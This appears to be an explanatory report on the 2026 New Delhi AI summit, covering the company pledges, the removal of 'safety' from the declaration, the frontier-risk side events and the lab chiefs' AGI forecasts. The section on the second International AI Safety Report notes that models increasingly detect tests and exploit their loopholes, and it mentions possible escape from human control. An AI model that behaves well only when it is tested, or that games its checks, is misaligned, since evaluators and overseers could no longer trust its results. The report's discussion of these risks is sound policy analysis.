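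Singh and colleagues count thirteen signatories, as does Kulkarni. The Asia Group names eleven, though its list has twelve entries because Anthropic appears twice. Seven of the eleven are foreign (Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and four are Indian (BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket). It is unclear who the other two signatories are. No Chinese developer is among the eleven, and neither is Elon Musk's xAI.

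Fortune discusses the pledges under the heading "A pair of safety commitments". The heading is generous, because neither pledge deals with the dangers that the first two summits were about, such as models that could help with weapons or cyberattacks. Still, a model that gives bad medical advice in Tamil is a safety problem for the people who rely on it.

### How the pledges differ from those made in Seoul

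The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies had signed at the Seoul summit, were much more demanding. Each company agreed to define the level of risk it would consider intolerable, test its models before and after release, and protect the weights of unreleased models from theft. (The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model.) If a company could not reduce a model's risks enough, it was not to release the model. All sixteen original signatories promised to publish their safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. The number of signatories later reached 20, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*.

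| | Seoul, 2024 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 16 companies at first, later 20 | 13 companies |
| Subject | Severe risks from the most capable models | How people use AI, and how well it works across languages and cultures |
| Main promise | Set risk thresholds and test models against them | Publish usage findings and improve multilingual tests |
| Deadline | Safety frameworks due before the Paris summit | Usage findings due by the Geneva summit; no date reported for the language pledge |
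| Limit on releasing models | No release if the company cannot reduce the risks enough | None |

All seven foreign companies that The Asia Group names had also signed in Seoul. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's article and AGORA's archived copy of the Seoul text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), together show this. The New Delhi pledges did not cancel the earlier ones, so on paper these companies are now committed to both sets, though not legally.

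On the eve of the Paris summit, anyone could check a company's website to see whether it had published the safety framework promised under the Seoul commitments, and several had not. It was much harder to know whether a company followed its framework, because each one set its own thresholds and ran most of the tests itself. Still, critics can use a published threshold to hold a company to account when it releases a new model.

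The New Delhi usage pledge can be checked in the same simple way, since by the Geneva summit a company will either have published something or not. But the standard is low. The pledge as reported does not specify which statistics to publish, for which countries or how often, so a single flattering chart might count. The language pledge has no reported minimum number of languages or target score, and any company that adds a few tests can fairly say it has "strengthened" its evaluations.

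The New Delhi pledges also cost the companies little. Usage reports attract attention to a company's products, and better performance in Hindi or Swahili brings in customers, whereas the Seoul promise to hold back a dangerous model could cost a company a great deal of money. Chandrasekhar and Ávila go further and see the New Delhi pledges as serving the rapid spread of AI with little regard for its harm to people or the environment. But pledges that suit the companies' interests are more likely to be kept, and governments need the data. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and civil society groups, welcomes the use of real-world data to understand AI's effects.

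### Have the companies done anything new?

As of December 2026, no company had missed the deadline for publishing usage findings, because the Geneva summit had not yet taken place. It is unclear how much the signatories have published since February specifically to meet the pledges, as some were already doing similar work. Anthropic had been publishing its Economic Index, a series of reports on the tasks for which people use its Claude models, since February 2025. OpenAI and outside economists published a large study of ChatGPT conversations in September 2025, and in November OpenAI released IndQA, a set of questions about Indian culture in a dozen languages. These companies could probably meet both pledges by continuing this work.

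The usage pledge would achieve more if signatories that have published little usage data began publishing it, or if the companies agreed on common measures. Each company now decides what counts as a user or a work task, so a labour ministry cannot easily combine their figures.

The most relevant new work for the language pledge that The Asia Group mentions is a set of Anthropic evaluations for Indian conditions. Anthropic's partners are Karya, which collects language data; Digital Green, which works with farmers; and Adalat AI. This is close to what the pledge asks for, because the partners know how people talk about crops or court cases. But Anthropic announced the work around the time of the summit, so it had presumably planned it before signing.

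Many languages with millions of speakers appear in only one benchmark, according to a Microsoft Research survey cited in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026). Translating an English test often doesn't help. A translated health test, for example, may contain little about tuberculosis, which is far more common in India than in most Western countries. *A Multilingual Paradigm* recommends Samiksha as a better model. Microsoft and the Collective Intelligence Project built this set of tests with Indian community health workers, who knew which words patients use and how long an answer they want. The paper does not present Samiksha as a result of the pledge.

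Bhatia and colleagues call the language pledge "a massive step forward", but they want independent researchers to run tests as well, and companies to publish detailed results regularly. Some companies give outside researchers access to their models, but the companies choose who gets it.

The signatories are expected to report their progress through existing channels such as the Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework, in which AI developers describe their safety practices. The framework grew out of the G7 group of rich democracies and has been running since February 2025. Nineteen companies supplied the first reports, according to *Reporting Framework* by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, publishes the reports it receives and will use those submitted by 1 September 2026 in its next review, according to its *Hiroshima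 AI Reporting Framework*.

The framework gives the public somewhere to look, but it is not well suited to usage statistics and language scores. It is a year older than the New Delhi pledges and builds on a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Brookings studied the first round and found that the format makes companies' reports hard to compare.

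## Why did the summit turn from safety to development?

Governments started the summit series to coordinate against threats from advanced AI, according to TIME, but the fourth declaration, from New Delhi, does not contain the word "safety". France had begun to widen the agenda in 2025, the United States then turned against the language of safety, and India wanted a summit about access, skills and practical uses. India's preference explains why safety became one of seven subjects. The word disappeared later, during drafting, probably as one of the concessions needed to get so many governments to sign.

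### Safety in the four declarations

Singh and colleagues count 15 references to "AI safety" in the Bletchley declaration, 14 in the Seoul declaration, 6 in the Paris statement and none in the New Delhi Declaration. They evidently counted every "safe" and "safety", with or without "AI" in front. Their figures for Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi are right by that method, but the body of the Seoul text, in the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), has only 12. The total reaches 14 only if the "safe" in the title and the word "safeguards" are included.

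| Declaration | "Safe" or "safety" in the body | Exact phrase "AI safety" | What it contains on the most capable models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 15 | 4 | A warning of possible catastrophic harm, and an agenda for research and testing |
| Seoul, 2024 | 12 | 7 | A "particular responsibility" for developers, and support for safety institutes |
| Paris, 2025 | 6 | 2 | Praise for the safety work of the first two summits |
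| New Delhi, 2026 | 0 | 0 | Nothing |

The exact phrase appears more often in the Seoul text than in the Bletchley text, even though the Seoul text is about half as long, so the decline began in Paris.

Word counts are a poor guide to what governments cared about, though they can show that a term was dropped. The phrase "developing countries" appears once each in the Bletchley declaration and the Paris statement but never in the New Delhi Declaration, although that was the only one of the three mainly about development.

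The counts also leave out the documents that governments agreed alongside the declarations. In Seoul, the leaders attached an annex on safety science to their declaration. At Bletchley, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), ten countries, the EU and ten companies backed a separate statement on testing. India and China were not among them. The same ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul declaration. (Singh and colleagues' table gives the total as nine countries but lists ten, and the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) confirms ten.) The most specific work on safety had therefore always been done by a small group, and some of the decline in the counts may simply reflect a larger number of signatories.

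That cannot be the whole explanation, because India and China did sign the Bletchley declaration, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Its signatories called it "especially urgent" to deepen their understanding of the risks and of ways to address them. In New Delhi, the endorsers noted that deepening their understanding of "the potential security aspects" remained "important". This wording may not have been based on the Bletchley sentence, but it refers to "aspects" rather than "risks" and does not convey the same urgency.

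"Security" is usually a narrower word than "safety". It suggests protection against deliberate attack, while safety also covers accidents and AI systems that escape human control, a danger the Bletchley signatories mentioned. The Bletchley declaration already named cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern, so it is hard to accept Singh and colleagues' claim that India broadened the earlier focus on safety to include security.

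### What changed between Paris and New Delhi

The French organisers were the first to widen the agenda substantially. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford-led memo written before the Paris meeting, noted that the summit's programme already had tracks on subjects including the future of work, innovation and culture. The six priorities in the Paris statement were access, trustworthy AI, innovation, jobs, sustainability and international cooperation, and "safe" was one adjective in a list of seven. Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI on the eve of the summit, which made investment one of its main stories.

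Donald Trump returned to the presidency three weeks before the Paris summit and immediately revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI, which had required developers to report safety tests of their most powerful models. In Paris, Vance spoke dismissively of "hand-wringing about safety", according to Brookings. The French programme predated the new administration, so Washington did not cause the agenda to broaden. But the United States had been one of the main backers of safety work at the first two summits. Once it no longer supported that work, any host that wanted it to sign a declaration had a good reason to avoid the word "safety".

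Days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In June 2025 the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Singh and colleagues describe these changes as a broadening, but they also report that the institutes moved away from bias and freedom of speech and towards national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological threats, the two fields that the Bletchley signatories had singled out. The renamed institutes thus kept much of the original subject, and Brookings notes that the American one still convenes an international network of such bodies. The New Delhi Declaration uses the word "security" but does not include the kind of testing programme that accompanied it in London and Washington.

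India had its own reasons to focus the summit on development. The Government of India's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) call the concentration of compute, data and models among "a few global players" a critical challenge. On this view, a country without a frontier lab first needs affordable computing power, trained people and applications that work in its own languages. Without them, it will have little AI to govern and little influence over anyone else's. According to the United Nations, Guterres had made a similar point in Paris when he warned of a world of AI "haves" and "have-nots". Brookings also attributes the shift towards spreading the use of AI to a widespread fear of exclusion.

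There was also some distrust of the safety agenda. India attended the Seoul summit but did not sign the leaders' text. Afterwards, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) reported a growing sense among experts that the countries with safety institutes might set global standards. A country outside that group would then have to accept tests and thresholds that others had designed.

However, India did not reject safety as a subject. Abhishek Singh, the head of the IndiaAI Mission, named it among India's aims in the month of the summit, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India to Shape AI Summit Around Shared Resources, Safety*. India also has an AI Safety Institute, which has kept "safety" in its name. The Atlantic Council reports that the government supports 13 safety projects, including one at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) in Jodhpur on "machine unlearning", which means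 making a model forget harmful or incorrect training data without fully retraining it. But the Atlantic Council article, written before the summit, described the institute as notably absent from the agenda.

The timing helps separate these causes. In December 2025, months after the British and American renamings, India still had a working group called "Safe and Trusted AI". India therefore made its own choice to treat safety as one pillar of seven. It also chose at first to keep the word "safe", but this changed in the two months before the summit.

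### How the "AI Safety Commons" lost its name

The best evidence of that change is the name of the working group's main project, the "AI Safety Commons for the Global South". On 9 December 2025, the Press Information Bureau's *IIT Madras and IndiaAI Mission to Host Global Conclave* (2025) announced a meeting in Chennai to discuss the project, which would have shared datasets, benchmarks and governance resources.

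The organisers took the idea seriously. CeRAI's *Conclave on Safe and Trusted AI* (2025), the programme from the responsible-AI centre at IIT Madras, gave the Commons a keynote, a panel and a closed roundtable for about 20 people on 11 December. The keynote speaker was Peter Mattson, president of MLCommons, which develops AI benchmarks. The planned panellists included specialists in frontier risk from Britain's AI Security Institute and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading labs.

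By 10 February 2026, when the Council of the European Union circulated the revised draft declaration, the project had been renamed the "Trusted AI Commons", but its contents had changed much less. The Chennai programme proposed a repository of datasets and benchmarks, tools and frameworks, best practices and governance protocols. The declaration lists "technical resources, tools, benchmarks and best practices". It omits the special focus on the Global South and describes the platform as one that "all can access".

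The framework published for the Commons is still largely about safety. According to Varsha Radhakrishnan of CPPR, a think tank in Kerala, it covers evaluation tools, methods for reducing bias, and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. In April, Singh and colleagues still used the old name, citing the "AI Safety Commons" as a sign that India remained committed to safety despite leaving the word out of the declaration. They did not mention that the declaration recognises what appears to be the same project under another name.

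The obvious explanation for the new name is that it was meant to make the declaration easier for the United States to sign, but no known document proves this. The dates would also fit an objection from another government or a decision by India alone. If the aim was to please Washington, it only partly succeeded. The United States endorsed the declaration, but Radhakrishnan reports that it was not among the 22 countries, including Britain, France, Japan and Brazil, that had endorsed the Commons framework itself by February.

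So the change of name did little damage to the Commons. The loss was more serious in the rest of the declaration's security section, because a library of tests doesn't oblige any developer to run them on a new frontier model or any government to ask for the results.

### Did the summit widen the agenda or abandon its purpose?

Supporters of the change argue that the earlier agenda suited only a few countries. Most governments cannot influence how a lab in California trains its next model, but they do have to decide whether a hospital should buy an AI diagnostic tool and whether anyone can check that it works in the local language. *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026), published by the South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, argues that the growing number of high-level AI events has helped to marginalise many of those countries' priorities.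 Singh and colleagues add that rules written around frontier models could entrench the existing concentration of the technology. If so, a summit devoted only to extreme risks would leave most countries watching others make the decisions, and would not address lack of access as a problem in its own right.

This is a good argument for adding development to the agenda, but a much weaker defence of the declaration India produced, because the text also leaves out the harms that people in poorer countries already face. JURIST's *India AI Impact Summit draws criticism* (2026) reports Amnesty International's complaint that the summit failed to deal meaningfully with predictive policing, biometric surveillance and automated welfare systems. The Bletchley, Seoul and Paris texts all mention human rights, but the New Delhi Declaration does not contain the words "rights" or "harm". Amba Kak of the AI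 Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, called the agenda "AI-industry approved", according to Free Malaysia Today. *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) also describes a move away from governance and safety, towards innovation and national AI champions.

Some supporters go further and treat the old agenda as speculative. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, welcomes a shift away from "theoretical hazards". But cyberattacks, one of the dangers governments named at Bletchley, are not theoretical, and a hazard that has not yet happened can still be worth preventing.

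One argument for keeping frontier safety at the centre, made by Velasco and colleagues, is that no other forum is dedicated specifically to the most capable AI systems, whereas many bodies already discuss AI for development. They also think a narrow scope helps to produce results, and point to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The early AI summits had some of this focus, and the Seoul safety commitments came out of it. They also say the involvement of heads of state strengthened the safety teams inside companies. A wide agenda brings in many more firms and disputes, which makes it harder to ask a few developers for anything specific.

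Countries without AI labs also have a stake in safety. If a model made in one country helps someone attack power grids or release a pathogen, the damage can spread to countries that had no say in its design. These countries benefit from a summit where their leaders can question the heads of the labs in person, perhaps more than they would from another platform for sharing good practice.

Staff of Google DeepMind and several AI safety organisations, who had a stake in the subject, helped write the memo, as did a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The memo's claim that the summit series is unique has also become somewhat weaker, because the safety institutes have their own network and the UN now has a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI. But neither UN body concentrates on the most capable systems, and the institutes' network is a technical body without heads of government.

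A harder problem for this side is that even a suitable forum can't make governments cooperate. The American delegation arrived rejecting global governance of AI, and Singh and colleagues see little interest in a global watchdog among the leading AI countries. A summit on frontier risk in February 2026 might well have ended with a stronger text and no American signature. India could reasonably prefer the signature, but that choice took away some of the series' reason to exist as a separate forum. The summit produced no strong pledges. Analysts had expected this because of its broad focus and the vague promises of earlier summits, the Oman Observer reports.

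### Do the two agendas compete?

A declaration can address both safety and development. The Bletchley Declaration covered both catastrophic risk and help for developing countries. A sentence on frontier models would have added perhaps 30 words to the New Delhi Declaration, but the signatories could not agree on including one.

Safety and development compete only a little for staff. Each of the seven working groups had its own chairs, and the people who buy GPUs for a national computing scheme are rarely the people who test models. Much of the testing that poorer countries need also serves both purposes. Checking whether a farming chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of pesticide in Marathi is safety work, and it is also necessary for the chatbot to be useful. The Atlantic Council treats safety as essential to the summit's other pillars, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative called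 for deployment that was both safe and inclusive in *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025). Even the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, discussed balancing open access, technological sovereignty and safety in its recommendations for the summit.

Safety and development work overlap less on frontier risks. Testing whether an unreleased model can help make a biological weapon requires access to the model and rare expertise, and a benchmark for farming advice can't replace that testing. A ministry with two officials working on AI would have to choose between following this work and running a skills programme, and it would probably choose the programme.

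The New Delhi programme had plenty of room for safety on panels, and specialists used it. Leaders' attention was scarcer, because presidents and lab chiefs were together for little more than a day, and India, as host, largely decided what they discussed.

Velasco and colleagues propose solving this problem by dividing the summit into two tracks. A core group of countries with advanced AI, together with the leading labs, would deal with frontier governance, while a wider group would discuss AI in the public interest, with an agenda set by the host. This would protect time for both subjects, but India and the South Centre would quickly notice that only core members could choose future hosts or host the summit themselves. Possible criteria for the core group include national AI capabilities, expert talent and jurisdiction over leading developers. India might qualify on talent, but most of the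 countries it claimed to speak for would not.

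## What was said about frontier AI risks at the side events?

Many specialists in frontier risk came to New Delhi, although the declaration left out their subject. They discussed a new scientific report on the dangers of advanced AI, met at three events organised by AI Safety Connect, and launched a research network for the Global South. Ministers and staff of leading AI companies took part. Proposals ranged from an international centre for AI accidents to a slowdown in the race to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at most intellectual work. By December 2026, no paper, test, agreement or funding was known to have begun at these meetings, apart from the research network.

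### The second International AI Safety Report

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) was published on 3 February 2026, about two weeks before the summit. It is the second edition of the scientific report that governments had backed at Bletchley Park, and it drew on more than 100 experts. A panel nominated by 29 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD gave technical advice, but the writers had full control of the content and made no policy recommendations.

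The report found that AI was improving quickly but unevenly. Leading systems had reached gold-medal standard on questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad, yet still struggled to count the objects in a picture. AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, could reliably complete some programming jobs that would take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. The report covers only evidence published before December 2025, and a year later agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

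The evidence of misuse was fairly strong for cyberattacks. In one competition, an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Criminals and state-linked groups were already using AI in their operations, though it was unclear whether attackers or defenders would gain more. The evidence on biological weapons was less direct. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help a novice make such a weapon. That uncertainty is a good reason for caution, but a novice might still fail, since materials may be hard to get.

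Models increasingly distinguished tests from real use and exploited loopholes in the tests. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test can pass and still be dangerous. This weakens any policy that relies on testing before release, including the one some governments and companies agreed on at Bletchley. Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems could not yet escape human control but were improving in relevant skills, such as working autonomously.

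The second edition of the report concentrates on risks from the most capable systems, while the first also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impact. The report's scope therefore narrowed as the summits' agenda widened. Vaishnaw nevertheless wrote a foreword, calling safety and security "critical priorities" and drawing attention to "if-then" commitments, in which a developer promises a specific safeguard if a model reaches a certain level of danger. Neither the declaration nor the company pledges that Vaishnaw announced that month include such commitments.

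The United States supported the first edition of the report, but Bengio confirmed that it commented on earlier drafts of the second and then declined to back the final version. It is unclear whether the administration objected to the findings or was simply avoiding another international project. The lack of US support made little practical difference, since American academics helped write the report and several American AI companies reviewed it. But within three weeks of declining to support this report on frontier risk, the United States had also endorsed a declaration that does not mention the subject.

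### What Bengio and the ministers made of it

Bengio presented the findings at the summit's research symposium and again at a 20 February session recorded in Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026). Asked what had changed most since 2025, he named the growing autonomy of AI systems. Chatbot users usually read an answer before acting on it, but an agent may work for hours or days with passwords and internet access, so people have fewer chances to catch a mistake. Bengio added that agents had begun to interact with each other, which researchers had barely studied and which already looked "a bit concerning".

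Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development, explained why a country without a frontier lab should care about frontier AI risks. Singapore does not build aircraft, she said, but it could not run a busy airport without taking an interest in how others build and maintain them. The analogy works up to a point, but an airport can turn away an unsafe plane, while a small country would find it much harder to keep out a model that anyone can download. Teo also cited a law Singapore had passed requiring online services to remove harmful AI-generated images once someone notifies them, a more modest example but probably a more useful one for other small states.

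Adam Beaumont, director of Britain's AI Security Institute, wanted many independent evaluators to check AI systems, as auditors check company accounts. The institute has published its own testing software, Inspect. Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official who advised on the report, asked for more attention to slower harms such as manipulation, anxiety about jobs and the loss of personal autonomy.

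Bengio also suggested adding policy options to future editions of the report, with the likely consequences of each but no recommendation. This would help ministries that have no scientific staff. It could also make the report harder to agree on, because governments that accept a finding may still object to including a particular law on the list.

At another session that day, Abhishek Singh of the Indian government's IndiaAI Mission said that identifying risks was not enough without the technical tools to measure and address them. He also pointed out that developers test most models mainly in English.

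### AI Safety Connect's three meetings

AI Safety Connect holds meetings on frontier safety at each AI summit and at the UN General Assembly. Its main day in New Delhi, listed as 18 February on the organisers' event page, drew about 250 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society, according to Lokmat Times' *AI Safety Connect convenes 250 global leaders in New Delhi* (2026). "The word safety keeps missing from the title," co-founder Cyrus Hodes said of the summits.

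Much of the day was about what countries other than the United States and China could do. The Dutch prime minister, Dick Schoof, argued that these "middle powers" together make up most of the world economy and hold important parts of the AI supply chain. Lucilla Sioli, head of the European AI Office, said that 27 companies had signed up to the EU's voluntary codes of practice. In a conversation with Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype and an early investor in DeepMind and Anthropic, Bengio predicted that AI would be able to do most human cognitive tasks within years rather than decades.

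On the evening of 19 February, AI Safety Connect and DGA Group brought companies together at the Imperial Hotel. Speakers came from Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon, and from Mastercard, which uses AI rather than building frontier models. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also took part. Hodes welcomed the commitments that Vaishnaw had announced hours earlier, but said they did not cover how companies assess risks before deployment or are held accountable for failures, LatestLY reported. The organisers asked companies to develop a shared language on safety, to let governments help write standards, and to bring "a commitment, a pilot, or a metric" to the next meeting. The report of the evening does not mention any company agreeing to do so.

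The third meeting was a ministerial panel inside the summit venue on 20 February. The panel's transcript in Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026) contains two very different ideas of what to do next.

Mathias Cormann, the OECD's secretary-general, wanted better reporting of accidents and near misses. Twenty-five organisations in nine countries had by then described how they manage AI risks under the Hiroshima framework. The next step would be a common format for reporting incidents, which could lead to an international response centre that passes alerts between governments and labs. Companies that reported in good faith would not face legal or commercial penalties. This protection matters because a lab that expects a lawsuit has a strong reason not to report incidents.

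Tallinn was more worried about what was happening inside the labs, where companies were in a "cutthroat race" to build superintelligence, and wanted them to slow down. Tallinn co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which had published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. More than 130,000 people had signed it. Tallinn argued that the huge cost of frontier AI makes a ban easier to enforce, since nobody can run a project on that scale if it is illegal.

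Cormann's plan is much easier to start, but it relies on learning from mistakes and would be little help if the first serious mistake could not be undone. Tallinn's plan is meant to prevent such a mistake. The argument about cost is persuasive about enforcement, but it doesn't explain why the governments concerned would pass the law. Tallinn conceded that the United States was conflicted because it relies on AI for economic power. The most realistic part of the proposal was the first step, for companies to tell the public more of what their leaders know.

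The other speakers' proposals were more practical. Teo asked for better testing tools within 12 months. Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, said standards have no effect without an agency to enforce them, and called for lasting institutions in Southeast Asia. Sangbu Kim of the World Bank said AI safety was underfunded and that countries should budget for it when they design a system, but nobody on the panel announced any funding.

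The Indian government's e-governance division (NeGD) published a short account of the panel titled *Global South Calls for Collective Action to Shape AI Safety and Standards*. The title overstates how well the panel represented the Global South, since Gobind was the only minister on it from a country that clearly belongs to that group.

### Government testers and Global South researchers

The international network of AI safety institutes also planned to meet at the summit. It had dropped "safety" from its name and become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members are the EU and nine countries, including the United States, Britain, Japan and Kenya, but not India.

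On 13 February the network published what its members agreed on. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, evaluators should decide what they want to find out before designing a test, describe their methods so others can repeat the work, and consider different languages and cultures, because a model's safeguards may work differently in each. Members had not agreed on how to test a complete AI system rather than the model inside it, or how much to publish about dangerous capabilities.

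This was useful technical work, but it came from a workshop in San Diego in December 2025. No record of the New Delhi meeting has been found, and it is unclear whether the more detailed guidance that Britain promised for later in 2026 has appeared. The American government was still willing to cooperate through the network, and evidently found shared test methods easier to accept than shared rules. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says the United States takes part to promote innovation, "reflect American values" and counter authoritarian influence.

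The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, which launched on 20 February, was the most concrete product of the side events. Its founders include Digital Futures Lab, an Indian research group, and the responsible-AI centre at IIT Madras. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) lists five projects for the network's first year: multilingual benchmarks, a classification of gender-related harms, guidance for governments buying AI, better evaluation methods, and tests of AI tools for health workers.

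Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave an example of what such tests might catch. A woman whose waters have broken may use a local phrase that translates as "thrown away water", and an AI system that takes it literally could miss an emergency. Most of the network's work similarly concerns systems already in use, not the extreme risks that Bengio and Tallinn had in mind. Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras also warned that several safety networks were starting at once and needed to coordinate.

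Civil society groups held their own meetings. On 16 February, the Global Network Initiative and a centre at National Law University Delhi brought together nearly 300 academics and campaigners, and they paid for about four dozen experts to travel to the summit. The subjects included safety frameworks and testing capacity, according to the Initiative's *MAP-AI at the India AI Impact Summit, 2026*. IT for Change held its *AI Governance from the South* roundtable across town on 18 February, the same day as AI Safety Connect's main event and the official research symposium, so people had to choose among the three.

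### Did the side events change anything?

Mark Brakel, policy director of the Future of Life Institute, told Fortune that people had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control "in the corridors with greater urgency than ever", but that these risks did not reach the official outcome. He is right about the outcome, but he is not a neutral observer, since the institute helped to sponsor AI Safety Connect. Those discussions could hardly have changed the declaration, because its wording was all but settled eight days before AI Safety Connect's main event. Getting frontier risk into a summit text requires persuading the host and the working groups months earlier.

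Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who opened the ministerial panel, was more hopeful. He called it a good sign that companies had made any commitments, and hoped these would begin a process leading to binding agreements in which governments ensure people's safety. There is some precedent for this. Bengio and colleagues note that a few jurisdictions have begun to turn voluntary risk management practices into legal requirements. But those practices already dealt with dangerous capabilities, which the New Delhi pledges leave out.

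Ravindran, a professor who chaired the official working group on safe and trusted AI, rejects the idea that the summit neglected safety. In the June podcast *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?* (Singh and Ravindran, 2026), he estimates that more than 60% of events dealt with "access, safety, cross-border collaboration, and related matters". Because that figure includes events about access, it is a poor measure of how many dealt with safety. Ravindran also thinks existential risk would have been the wrong opening topic for a summit in the Global South.

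There has been little follow-up. AI Safety Connect said it would soon publish the results of its closed-door talks with senior industry figures, but no such publication has been found. Singapore was preparing a second edition of its research priorities for AI safety, but Teo described this as work already planned. In June, Ravindran described the Global South network as still taking shape and mentioned no published results. The official Trusted AI Commons had too little funding to develop new tests, so it was to begin as a collection of existing ones.

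The meetings may still have helped people from governments and labs get to know each other, though this is hard to trace. Alanoca and Okolo observe that events like AI Safety Connect have become more formal as the official summits have narrowed their focus. This gives safety specialists a regular place to meet, but it also makes it easier for a summit host to leave safety to them.

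## What did the heads of AI labs say about AGI and superintelligence?

On the summit's main stage, the heads of three leading AI companies forecast how soon AI would match or surpass people. Sam Altman of OpenAI said early superintelligence might be only a couple of years away. Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI to overtake most people at most mental tasks within a few years. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work, was five to eight years away, then said a day later that it might arrive within five. These forecasts describe different milestones, so their dates aren't directly comparable. All three men wanted governments involved, but only Altman suggested a new international body.

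### What each of them forecast

Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all gave keynotes on Thursday 19 February, and Hassabis had also spoken the day before. The wording of the keynotes comes from Digital Watch's automatic transcripts, *Keynote-Sam Altman* (2026), *Keynote-Demis Hassabis* (2026) and *Keynote-Dario Amodei* (2026). The transcripts garble a few sentences, but Outlook Business reported Altman's main claims in nearly the same words.

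| Speaker and date | Milestone | When | Speaker's definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, 19 February | "Early versions of true superintelligence" | Perhaps "only a couple of years away" | At some point in its development, better than any executive at running a major company, or better at research than the best scientists |
| Altman, 19 February | More of the world's "intellectual capacity" inside data centres than outside | By the end of 2028 | None given |
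| Amodei, 19 February | AI that surpasses most people at most mental tasks | "Only a small number of years" | AI agents that are more capable than most people at most things and coordinate at superhuman speed |
| Hassabis, 18 February | AGI | "Maybe in the next five to eight years" | A system with the full range of human cognitive abilities |
| Hassabis, 19 February | AGI | "Maybe within the next five years" | As above |

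Altman hedged the most. His forecast assumed that AI would continue on its "current trajectory", and he called the 2028 claim extraordinary and said "of course we could be wrong". Amodei gave no year. He argued that AI had been improving exponentially for ten years, in "a sort of Moore's law for intelligence". Moore's law is the long-running trend for the number of transistors on a chip to double about every two years. His forecast therefore depends on AI continuing to improve exponentially.

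Asked whether AI already matched human intelligence, Hassabis said "I don't think we are there yet", according to NDTV's *AI Can Win Math Gold But Miss Easy Sums*. He listed three gaps: models stop learning once their training ends, they cannot plan over years, and they can win a gold medal in mathematics yet fail an easy question when someone rephrases it. He expected the solution to combine models like Google's Gemini, which learn how the world works from existing information, with planning and learning by trial and error.

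The press made Hassabis sound more definite than he was. On the 18th he estimated that AGI was five to eight years away, which means 2031 to 2034, but Business Today took this to mean that it could arrive by the end of the decade. Business Today also dated the talk to Tuesday, while IANS's *AGI on the horizon, AI a huge opportunity for India's youth* (2026) places it on Wednesday. On Thursday he said "within the next five years", which was probably loose phrasing, since he did not mention any new evidence. The early 2030s is a fair summary of both remarks.

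### Why the dates are hard to compare

Amodei's milestone is the easiest of the three to reach. An AI system that outperformed most people at coding, accounting and legal research would be well on the way to it, even if it never had an original idea in physics. Hassabis would not call that system AGI. His proposed test, reported in Business Chief's *DeepMind CEO*, is to train a model only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it comes up with general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity. Most people could not do that, but Hassabis counts the abilities of the best human minds as part of human intelligence. Because they are predicting different milestones, Amodei could be right about 2028 and Hassabis about 2033.

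Altman's forecast is harder to reconcile with Hassabis's. An AI system that does better research than the best scientists should be able to pass the Einstein test, but Altman expected superintelligence years before Hassabis expected AGI. Altman's phrase "early versions" may explain some of the gap. He said a superintelligence would outdo executives and scientists "at some point on its development curve", so OpenAI could announce an early version in 2028 that doesn't yet outdo either.

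Altman's claim about data centres has the most definite date, but there is no agreed way to measure "intellectual capacity". Data centres might already be ahead if it were measured in pages of text written per day, but would probably be far behind if it were measured in sound decisions or useful discoveries.

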